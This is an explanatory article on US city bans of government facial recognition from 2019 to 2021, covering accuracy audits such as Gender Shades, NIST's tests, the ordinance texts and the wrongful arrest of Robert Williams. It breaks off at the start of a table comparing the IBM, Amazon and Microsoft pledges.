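# US city bans on facial recognition, 2019 to 2021

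## How facial recognition works and what the audits of 2018 and 2019 found

Facial recognition software compares images of faces to confirm or find out who a person is. Between May 2019 and the end of 2021, about two dozen local governments in the United States, beginning with San Francisco, barred their police and other agencies from using it. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using it on the public. A ban here means a law with no end date, even if it has exceptions. A moratorium is a halt that lasts for a set time or until a condition is met, such as the passage of a federal law.

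Supporters of the bans made two arguments. The first was that facial recognition makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, and a mistake in a police search can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The second was that even software that made no mistakes would let a government track anyone past any camera. The evidence about mistakes came mostly from a few tests published between February 2018 and December 2019. Those tests measured different things, and much of the dispute over them comes from applying results about one kind of software to another.

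### How a police search runs

A search begins with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a security camera. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe the next steps in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. NIST is the federal agency that tests this software. The software finds the face in the picture, and a neural network turns it into a template, a list of numbers that encodes the person's identity. Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity, but it works just as well on people who weren't in those photographs. The software then compares the new template with those in a police database, often made from mugshots, and gives each comparison a similarity score. Each vendor defines its own scale, so an 80 in one product may not mean the same as an 80 in another.

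The operator can set a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software pairs images of two different people, but more misses, in which it fails to connect two images of the same person. In an investigation, the operator may set the threshold to zero. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, ranked by score, even when the person in the picture is not in the database. A human examiner decides whether anyone on the list is the right person. Grother and colleagues cite research in which people's performance on this task varied widely, was often poor, and depended partly on the race and sex of both the examiner and the faces.

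Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database for the person in an image. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a face matches one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks. Gender classification software labels a face male or female without identifying anyone or comparing the image with another, and it uses different methods from the other two.

Identification is much harder than verification because of the size of the database. A rate of one false match per million comparisons of two different people would be very good for unlocking a phone. But when software with that rate compares one stranger's face with a database of a million people, the expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one per search. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With a database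 of ten million people, the expected number of false matches is ten.

NIST (2022) gives a general version of this calculation, which adds up the false match rates between the person searched for and each demographic group in the database. The make-up of the database matters because software confuses people of the same sex, age and race far more often than people paired at random. Some identification products do not follow the simple rule, and their false matches stay roughly level as the database grows.

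### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, began studying these products after face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research published *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the audit cited in most later arguments. They started with the photo collections that researchers used to measure accuracy, which underrepresented darker-skinned women. In one government collection, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a product could fail badly on those women and still have an excellent overall score.

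"Gender Shades," a 2018 paper, used a new collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the range of skin color. Three people, including the researchers, labeled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale of skin types that dermatologists use, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive labels. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through the gender classification services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii.

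| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The 34.7% error rate compares with 50% for random guessing.

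Picture quality might have explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and less varied in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that the errors might come from face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that go along with dark skin and were rare in the training photographs, rather than from dark skin itself.

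*Gender Shades* tested gender classification and left identification to future work. Its introduction discusses police searches and the danger of a wrongful accusation, which may help explain why so many people later quoted the 34.7% as the rate at which police software misidentifies Black women, although the audit provides no way to derive that rate.

### Amazon's sales to police and the ACLU's test

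Three months later, on May 22, 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records about Rekognition, a face analysis and recognition service that Amazon sells through its cloud business and that police were already using. According to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, the city of Orlando, Florida, and the sheriff of Washington County, Oregon, had become customers in 2017. The sheriff's office had built a database of at least 300,000 mugshots and a mobile app that let deputies search it. It had also signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon, which the county cited when it withheld documents from the ACLU. Orlando received free consulting for a trial of live searches on city cameras.

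The ACLU asked both governments for any record of a public discussion before they acquired the service, and neither identified one. The sheriff paid $6 to $12 a month, according to Privacy International's *Amazon provides low-cost automated facial recognition to US police*, so the expense was unlikely to come up in a budget hearing. The ACLU and 40 other groups demanded that Amazon stop letting governments use Rekognition, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military*. In June, investors and some Amazon employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, with much the same demand.

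On July 26, 2018, the ACLU published a test of identification using Amazon's Rekognition (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). It searched 25,000 public arrest photographs for the face of every sitting member of the House and Senate, with the match threshold left at Amazon's default of 80%. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, including the civil rights leader John Lewis and five other members of the Congressional Black Caucus, with other people's mugshots. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

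With 535 members, those percentages imply a false match for roughly one in ten members of color and one in 25 of the others. The numbers are small, about 11 members of color and 17 others. The arrest database may also explain part of the gap, because a Black congressman has more lookalikes in a database that contains many Black men. The test could not separate that effect from a fault in the software.

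Amazon objected to the test's 80% confidence threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported a spokesperson's statement that 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that the company guided police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommended 99% for police work in a post excerpted as *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon reran the test on a larger set of faces and reported no misidentifications.

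The ACLU replied that 80% was Amazon's default setting, that Amazon never asked customers what they were using the product for, and that Amazon's website used 80% in an example of checking a user's identity. The ACLU (2018) also noted that in June 2017 Amazon and Washington County had jointly published instructions for searching arrest photographs, and that those instructions set the threshold at 85%.

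Amazon was right that the setting matters. At 99%, most or all of the 28 false matches would probably have disappeared, though the software would also have missed more true matches. But the test showed how the product performed at its default settings, and the 2017 instructions suggest that a police customer was working much closer to the ACLU's setting than to 99%. Washington County's database was also twelve times the size of the one in the test, and at a given threshold a larger database normally produces more false matches.

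### The follow-up audit

In January 2019 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto published *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which examined whether publicly naming companies had led them to fix their products. In August 2018 they had retested Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on the parliamentary portraits used in the first audit, and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, with Microsoft's down to 1.5%. IBM said that its new model, trained on half a million more balanced images, was not specifically a response to the first audit, though it had taken up the questions Buolamwini raised. Amazon and Kairos did much worse, misclassifying the gender of 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned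 women respectively. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* gives Amazon's error rate on lighter-skinned men as zero.

Wood responded in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main complaint was that the audit had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, and that this does not show how well Rekognition matches faces. He added that the researchers had used a version older than Amazon's November 2018 update and had not stated their confidence threshold. Amazon had tested the new version on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in gender classification. In a separate test of recognition, Amazon compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces at the 99% threshold and found no false matches. The Information Technology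 and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, agreed with Wood's main complaint. Its *Note to Press* (2019) said that nearly all coverage had confused facial analysis with facial recognition.

Buolamwini replied that companies should check every system that analyzes faces. In a post quoted by WHYY, she wrote that if one product a company sells has shown bias on human faces, there is reason to doubt that its other products are free of it. About 45 researchers from universities and technology companies then signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

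Her reply gives a reason for suspicion but no measurement. Amazon produced its own figures, and Wood's post said that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside the company's cloud, which kept it out of NIST's trials. So in early 2019 the public had good independent evidence about how Rekognition classified gender but very little about how accurately it identified people.

### The NIST study

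In December 2019, NIST published evidence on facial recognition, though not on Amazon's system. Grother and colleagues noted that critics had widely cited the gender classification audits against facial recognition, which those audits had not evaluated, so they measured the same effects in recognition algorithms. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa and immigration application portraits, and pictures from border crossings. None came from surveillance video or the internet.

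In verification, false match rates differed between groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred, depending on the algorithm. On the application portraits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates rose for children and the elderly. These gaps arise because the same threshold is usually used for everybody. When software tends to give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, more of those pairs exceed the threshold.

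Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, though the study did not examine causes. Rates of missed matches varied much less across groups, usually by less than a factor of three, and on mugshots they were lowest for Black people.

NIST tested identification using 1.6 million FBI mugshots. It reported more false matches for Black women, and warned that the consequences in this kind of search could include false accusations. But it could detect no difference between groups in false matches for algorithms from a few developers, including the French company Idemia and NEC of Japan. The NEC algorithm was on many measures the most accurate NIST had tested.

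Each side cited the NIST results that supported its position. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, led with the hundredfold difference in *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) and repeated its call for a moratorium. ITIF, in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), responded that the best identification algorithms had "undetectable" gaps and that most algorithms missed Black men less often than white men. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, argued that the technology worked far better across racial groups than press reports had suggested.

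The hundredfold figure is a ratio between two rates. If both are tiny, it may make little difference at a phone's lock screen, but it can matter a great deal in a search of a large database. Suppose one threshold gives a false match rate of one in a million for one group and ten in a million for another. Under the simple rule above, a search of a million faces yields one expected false match for a person in the first group and ten for a person in the second. ITIF is right about misses, but its point does little to address the worry about wrongful arrests, because a miss leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false match puts an innocent person on the list.

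Its point about the best algorithms is stronger, because a department that bought one and used a threshold could expect false matches to be spread about evenly across groups, at least on photographs as good as mugshots. But departments did not have to buy one. Grother and colleagues also call the algorithm's gap in false matches "immaterial" when investigators set the threshold to zero and take the top 50 candidates, since every search then returns 50 names and the outcome depends on the examiner.

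Accuracy has improved since. In slides with results up to 2026, NIST charts the products of one Denver company, Rank One Computing, from 2017 onward, with the false match rate held at one in a million. NIST describes "broad durable gains" and names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. These results measure overall accuracy and do not show how far the gaps between groups have closed. NIST tracks those gaps, for verification, on its *FRTE Demographics* page, where the table, last updated in March 2025, still shows error rates that vary by age, sex and race.

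Better facial recognition software has not ended wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented in the United States as of March 2026. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit became the first widely known case in 2020. In another, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. A better algorithm might not have matched her, but anyone who compared her with the footage could have caught the mistake.

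### What Buolamwini and Gebru asked for

In the 2018 paper *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru called on companies to publish accuracy figures for each demographic group and to work on closing the gaps. They also wanted continued monitoring of how accurate police systems were and how police used them. They wrote that accountability should include ways for people to give consent and seek redress, but did not develop the idea.

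In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony to a House committee on May 22, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and other facial analysis until regulations were in place. She had earlier worked with a center at Georgetown University to draw up a voluntary pledge for companies that sold the technology, but very few had signed. She also asked for opt-in consent for consumer products, independent testing of vendors, and NIST results broken down by combinations such as sex and skin type.

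She testified eight days after San Francisco's supervisors voted for their ban, and she cited the vote as a sign of growing public awareness. Besides discussing error rates, she warned that authoritarian governments, advertisers and personal enemies could all abuse such tools "regardless of accuracy." Her own proposal allowed for police to use the technology again under rules written with the communities it affects. She later co-wrote a proposal for a federal office to oversee the technology, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration.

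## 2019: the first bans, in San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley

### From oversight to a ban

The first bans grew out of a broader campaign about police surveillance. In 2016 the ACLU and 16 other national groups, among them the NAACP and the Tenth Amendment Center, which opposes the growth of federal power, began promoting ordinances that require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before an agency acquires or uses it. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation* listed principles including a transparent process with a real role for the public, approval only for specific uses, annual reports, and no exemption for equipment already in service. Under such a law, the sheriff of Washington County would have needed a public vote before starting to use Rekognition, even at a few dollars a month.

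San Francisco was the first city to prohibit facial recognition rather than let officials decide whether to approve it. In January 2019 Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which required approval for other surveillance tools and prohibited facial recognition. In his fact sheet, *"Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance" & Facial Recognition Ban*, Peskin described the bill as a way to carry out Proposition B, a privacy policy that voters had approved in November 2018. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* gives other cities a ban that a council can pass alone or, as in San Francisco, as part of an oversight ordinance.

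Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traced the ordinance to an error by an automated license-plate reader, which wrongly flagged Denise Green's Lexus as stolen. Six police officers forced her out of the car and onto her knees at gunpoint, and the city spent $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. Officials came to see the plate reader's flaws as part of a wider potential for abuse, which helps explain why the ordinance covers plate readers, cameras and social media monitoring as well as facial recognition.

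Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, helped draft the bill. Another influence was Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, a citizen body that reviews the city's surveillance technology. Nextgov's *Can the Bay Area Rein In the Surveillance Tools It Created?* (2019) credited the commission's work with bringing both Oakland and San Francisco close to a ban. A coalition of 25 groups wrote to city officials in support of the bill. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, the coalition included the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, along with Color of Change, the Coalition on Homelessness and the Harvey Milk LGBTQ Democratic Club.

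The supervisors approved the ordinance 8 to 1 on May 14, 2019. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor, voted no, and two of the bill's sponsors were absent. A week later the board took up an amended version, which passed 10 to 1 on June 4, with Stefani again voting no, and became the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019). Mayor London Breed let it become law without her signature.

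On May 14, the supervisors spent no time debating the ban itself and concentrated on the burden that the approval process would place on city agencies, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. The police department had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, so officers had less reason to fight for it than for their cameras and plate readers. Most of the questions recorded in sf.citi's *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo to members of a local technology industry group, concern staffing and existing contracts. A police representative estimated that the department would need two to four employees to do the paperwork.

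### What San Francisco prohibited

The ordinance became Chapter 19B of the administrative code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019). It defines face recognition technology as any fully or partly automated process that helps to identify people or verify their identity from their faces. The definition covers both identification, such as a search of mugshots, and verification, such as a phone unlocking when it recognizes its owner. It does not cover gender classification software, the kind *Gender Shades* tested. A department would probably have needed the supervisors' approval for such software under the rest of the chapter.

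The ban is in Section 19B.2(d), which as first passed made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition, or any information obtained from it. "Obtain" covers free trials as well as purchases, and "access" includes logging in to a system that somebody else owns. The ban on information applies to a detective who asks another agency for a result instead of using the software.

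A department does not violate the ban if it inadvertently receives information from facial recognition, as long as it did not request the information and logs the event in its surveillance report. For example, if a store's security staff identify a shoplifter with their own software and send the name to the police unprompted, the police may use the name. The chapter does not limit the use of facial recognition by private companies or residents.

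The ban also does not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport or port. The District Attorney and the Sheriff can claim an exemption when they are investigating or prosecuting crimes, because California law treats both as county officers and bars cities from interfering with that work. To do so, they must certify in writing to the Controller, the city's chief financial officer, that a specific technology is necessary. They must also explain how the chapter would obstruct their work, or declare that even an explanation would obstruct it. The supervisors can then hold a hearing and request the official's attendance, but the chapter does not let them refuse the exemption.

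Both officials have used this provision heavily. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), by the San Francisco Controller's Office, counted 26 exempt technologies at the District Attorney's office and 22 at the Sheriff's, which runs the jails. It gave facial recognition software as an example at each office but did not report how often either used it. Both offices can therefore have software that the San Francisco police cannot.

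The chapter is less clear about whether the ban applies in an emergency. Section 19B.7 lets a department temporarily acquire or use surveillance technology "without following the provisions of this Chapter 19B" when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The department must stop within seven days and report to the supervisors within 60. A police lawyer could argue that an emergency suspends the ban too, because the chapter's general definition of surveillance technology includes facial recognition software. But the ban applies "notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter 19B," which include the emergency clause. The current text of the ban also lists the subsections that contain its exceptions, and 19B.7 is not among them. The better reading is that the ban still applies, but the supervisors could have settled the matter by adding a few words to 19B.7.

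Enforcement depends on lawsuits. A person must first give the city written notice of a violation and 30 days to correct it. After that, the person can ask a court to order the city to comply, and if they win, the city must pay their legal fees. The chapter does not provide for damages. A clause in the bill would have made knowing misuse a misdemeanor, but it is not in the code. The Controller's Office found that no city body monitors complaints about violations. If a department fails to report a complaint against itself, the supervisors and the public may never learn of it.

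### The December amendment

The ban's broad definition soon caused a problem. A phone that can unlock by recognizing a face contains software that verifies a person's identity, so a department that kept such phones was retaining facial recognition technology, even if nobody switched the feature on. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 for a fix that Peskin sponsored, *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019).

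It lets departments keep a device with facial recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature and it cannot be deleted. The department must also need the device for other essential functions, must not have acquired it for facial recognition, and must not use the feature. Before buying new devices with the feature, officials must state in writing that no version without it is available. City employees may therefore carry phones with facial recognition but must unlock them another way.

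The amendment made two other changes that had little to do with phones. Only people affected by a violation can now sue, and they cannot sue if the city corrects it within the 30 days. The supervisors also added the words "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" to both halves of the ban. Read narrowly, the half about information now covers only results produced on the city's own equipment, so a detective could ask another agency for a search. That reading is hard to reconcile with the exception for unsolicited information, which would have little purpose if the ban did not cover results from outside. But the original wording was clearer, and requests to other agencies later became a main way around the ban.

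### Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley

Somerville, a city of about 81,000 people near Boston, passed the second ban by a vote of 11 to 0 on June 27, 2019, and its mayor signed it the next day. According to VentureBeat, the ACLU helped write both this ban and San Francisco's. Somerville's ordinance only banned facial recognition and did not create an approval process for other technologies.

Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) defines the technology more broadly than San Francisco's law does. The definition includes "capturing information about an individual" from the face, which seems to cover software that guesses a person's sex or mood. The ban also applies to the city's contractors and vendors. This text has no exception for emergencies, phones or unsolicited results, but councilors were amending the bill until late in the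 process, so the final law may differ in places.

Somerville's city council spent several hours on enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Somerville second U.S. city to ban public biometric facial recognition*. Anyone the city subjects to facial recognition in violation of the ordinance can sue for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 per violation, whichever is greater. The ordinance also excludes evidence derived from the technology, but only in proceedings "subject to the jurisdiction of the City of Somerville." A city council has no authority over the state courts where Massachusetts tries crimes, so the rule would probably not help a defendant at a criminal trial.

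Oakland had already passed an oversight ordinance in May 2018. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission wrote the ban, according to Gizmodo's *Oakland Becomes Third U.S. City to Ban Government Use of Face Recognition*, and the council approved it unanimously on July 16, 2019, then gave final approval on September 17. Oakland added "request" to the list of prohibited acts, which makes it harder to argue that police may ask another agency for a search. The Tenth Amendment Center (2019) confirmed that the ban covers information from systems that outside agencies run.

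Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) widened the ban to other kinds of remote biometric recognition and to predictive policing. It also avoids San Francisco's uncertainty about emergencies. Oakland's emergency clause suspends only the section that requires council approval, and the ban applies despite anything else in the chapter. People can sue the city without a notice period, for at least $1,000 or $100 per day of violation, whichever is greater.

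Berkeley's council voted 9 to 0 for its ban on October 15, 2019, shortly after California's governor signed a bill barring facial recognition on police body cameras for several years. The Berkeley City Council's *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S* (2019) exempted ordinary phones from the start, so Berkeley did not need an amendment like San Francisco's. It also has the widest exception for police. The city must destroy facial recognition results it receives by accident and may not use them. But the same section allows police to keep unsolicited evidence about a specific crime, and provides that nothing in the chapter limits the use of such information in a criminal investigation.

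The Tenth Amendment Center warned that Berkeley's exception could permit "wink-wink, nudge-nudge" arrangements, in which another agency learns informally what Berkeley's police want and provides it. San Francisco's exception could be abused in the same way. Both cities require officials to log what they receive, so a suspicious pattern might show up in the annual reports, if departments fill them in honestly.

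| | San Francisco | Somerville | Oakland | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council votes in 2019 | 8–1 on May 14; 10–1 on June 4 for the amended version | 11–0 on June 27 | Unanimous on July 16; no dissent on September 17 | 9–0 on October 15 (first reading) |
| Unsolicited results | Usable if logged | No exception in the text described above | Since 2021, staff must destroy and report them, unless the law requires keeping evidence that helps a defendant | Usable in criminal investigations |
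| Phones with face unlock | Allowed since December 2019, with the feature unused | No exception in the text described above | Employees may unlock phones with their faces (2021 text) | Exempt |
| Lawsuits | Court orders only, after 30 days' notice | Court orders and damages, no notice period | Court orders and damages, no notice period | Court orders, after 90 days' notice |

Somerville and Oakland have the stronger laws on paper. A single search there can cost the city at least $1,000, while a department caught breaking the ban in San Francisco or Berkeley can avoid a court order by stopping before a deadline. But people can sue only after they learn of a search, and none of the four laws requires police to notify the people they search for.

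### Error and surveillance

One argument for a ban was that facial recognition makes errors. Rebecca Kaplan, the president of Oakland's council, warned in a memo quoted by Common Dreams (2019) that misidentification "could lead to the misuse of force, false incarceration, and minority-based persecution." Peskin's fact sheet and the preamble to Somerville's ordinance make similar claims.

All four councils voted before NIST published its December 2019 study, when the best-known evidence of unequal error across demographic groups was *Gender Shades* and the ACLU's test of Rekognition. NIST confirmed the councils' concern about false matches for many algorithms, but not for the best identification products. If unequal error were the only reason for a ban, a city could lift it after buying one of those products and setting a suitable threshold.

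The argument about tracking gets stronger as the software improves. On the day of San Francisco's first vote, EFF wrote that even if developers fixed the errors, the technology could soon track people in real time as they worshipped, protested or spent time with a partner. Hofer told Mehrotra that his biggest concern was that facial recognition would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance." Mehrotra cites a 2016 Georgetown Law study which found that half of Americans were already in a facial recognition database accessible to law enforcement.

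Two Berkeley councilmembers, Harrison and Davila (2019), made the fullest case for a ban in *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*. They cited the ACLU's test but argued that facial recognition's problems were not only technical. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to specify whom or what the police will search or seize, and they argued that a system scanning everyone cannot meet that requirement. They also feared that facial recognition would keep people away from protests. Citing an article by Cagle and Hofer, they noted that in the 1970s local authorities, including San Francisco's police, had kept intelligence files on more than 100,000 people, among them civil rights demonstrators and union members. Those files took decades to compile, but Cagle and Hofer wrote that with facial recognition the authorities could gather information on as many people in a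 few hours.

The constitutional claim is less certain than Harrison and Davila made it sound. The Controller's Office summarized two cases with different outcomes. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the courts held that federal agents had conducted an unreasonable search when they tracked a car for 28 days with a GPS device. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that agents did not need a warrant to record a man's house for 18 months with cameras on utility poles, though the judges were uneasy about where such surveillance might lead.

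The argument also applies much better to some uses of facial recognition than to others. Live identification of everyone who passes a camera would give the police a power they have never had. Searching a mugshot database for one robbery suspect is closer to what detectives have long done with books of photographs. A city worried mainly about mass tracking could have banned live identification and regulated the rest. The supporters' best answer is that a database and software bought for single searches would make it cheap to add tracking later. EFF similarly argued that preventing the technology's adoption is far easier than removing it once it has done harm.

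Some supporters did not expect the bans to last forever. Ben Ewen-Campen, who championed Somerville's ordinance, wanted it to stand "until our society can come up with transparent democratic regulations" (Grimes 2019, *Facial recognition technology banned by city*). Kade Crockford, technology director of the ACLU of Massachusetts, told Vice that the group was seeking a statewide moratorium. Peskin also expected to amend San Francisco's ordinance as policy evolved.

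### The case for regulation instead

The San Francisco Police Officers Association, the officers' union, did not attend the committee hearing on Peskin's bill. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police rally opposition to proposed law*, it sent supporters a form letter to forward to the supervisors. The letter warned that excessive bureaucracy would hinder the police and complained that the drafters had not consulted people who work in security. The union backed amendments from Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, which included expiration after one year and exemptions for the airport, the port and the Giants' baseball stadium. The final law exempts the federally regulated parts of the airport and port but has no expiration date and no exemption for the stadium. Meredith Serra, a member of Stop Crime SF, said that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in public places already full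 of phones and cameras.

Peskin replied that San Francisco could have "good policing without being a police state," and that the police would get better information through trust than through surveillance. Serra also overlooks the difference between being seen and being identified. People watching security footage usually don't know the passersby in it, but facial recognition can name a passerby and then link that person's appearances on cameras across the city.

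ITIF, the think tank that had defended facial recognition against the audits, also opposed the ban. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, argued that the city should put safeguards on the technology instead, since it helps police find suspects and missing people faster and at lower cost. He dismissed comparisons with China, which lacks America's constitutional protections, and joked that San Francisco was more likely to end up like Cuba, "frozen in time with outdated technology." Cagle had made the China comparison, pointing to the use of facial recognition there to track and control populations.

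Castro was right that a ban gives up the benefits along with the harms. San Francisco's ordinance has no exception for finding a missing child, unless its emergency clause applies. The supervisors could have put facial recognition through the approval process that the same ordinance created for other surveillance technology, and allowed it only for serious crimes, with a high match threshold and a rule against arrests based on a match alone. Instead, they ruled it out in advance, finding that its dangers to civil rights and liberties substantially outweigh its "purported benefits."

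The later record of that approval process partly supports both sides. When the Controller's Office audited it in October 2025, 31 technologies that the city had used since before the 2019 law still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The city had kept using them, which the law allows until the supervisors vote. If the police had been using facial recognition in 2019 under the same rules, they might have continued for years without anyone approving how they used it. The union's complaint about bureaucracy was also fair, since the auditors found that a device for counting park visitors goes through the same process as a drone with facial recognition. San Francisco had one full-time employee administering the ordinance. San Jose, which according to the audit has no such ban and bases its scrutiny of each technology on the risk, had four full-time employees and one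 part-time employee.

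## 2020 and 2021: Boston, the company moratoria, Portland and the cities that followed

Before the summer of 2020, only cities in the San Francisco Bay Area and Massachusetts had passed bans. On May 25, a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man. The protests that followed drew attention to how police use technology to track people, according to *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020). Between June 8 and June 11, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on their facial recognition businesses. On June 24, Boston's city council voted for a ban. The same day, the ACLU filed a complaint with Detroit about the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a false facial recognition match.

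### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018, someone stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, who searched a database that included driver's license photos. The search returned an expired license photo of Robert Williams as a possible match.

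Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, published in The New York Times on June 24, 2020, identified the software's supplier as DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company whose product used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. The state police sent the result back with a warning that it was a lead, not probable cause for arrest. NEC had done well in NIST's identification tests, but those used mugshots, which are much clearer than a still from a shop camera. Michigan was also not necessarily running the version that NIST tested.

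Detroit police then put Williams's license photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor for Shinola, who picked him out. The contractor had not been at the store during the theft and had only watched the same poor footage. The lineup therefore added almost no evidence, because the software had already searched for a face resembling the one in the footage, and the contractor could only agree that there was a resemblance.

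A detective applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate facts that would have cast doubt on the match and the lineup. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded cell, where, according to Metro Times, he had to sleep on a cement floor. Courthouse News reported that at the time of the theft he was leaving work in a town 40 minutes from the store.

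Williams sued in April 2021 and settled on June 28, 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change how its police use facial recognition. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the new rules. Police may not hold a lineup based on a facial recognition lead alone, and a lead plus a lineup identification is never enough for a warrant. Detectives must document other evidence and get two supervisors to approve the warrant application. Witnesses see one photo at a time, so they cannot choose the closest likeness, and the lineup may not reuse the photo that the software found.

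Analysts must also record how many other photos of the same person were in the database but the search did not return. If the software returns a man's expired license photo and misses his current one, that is a reason to doubt the match. Detroit must audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get a warrant, and tell prosecutors about any that rested only on a match, or only on a match and a lineup. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

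The settlement lets Detroit keep using facial recognition, and Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that the settlement gave Williams and the ACLU only part of what they had hoped for. The ACLU called the rules the best in the nation for departments that insist on using the technology, though it considers any police use deeply problematic. The rules would have prevented Williams's arrest if detectives had followed them, but they do little to address the worry about mass tracking.

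### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft promised

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced his company's decision in a letter to five Democratic members of Congress, which Bernoff reprinted in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*. Amazon announced its decision in two paragraphs on its website. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke at an online event. The three companies' promises differed in scope.

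| | IBM, June 8 | Amazon, June 10 | Microsoft, June 11 |
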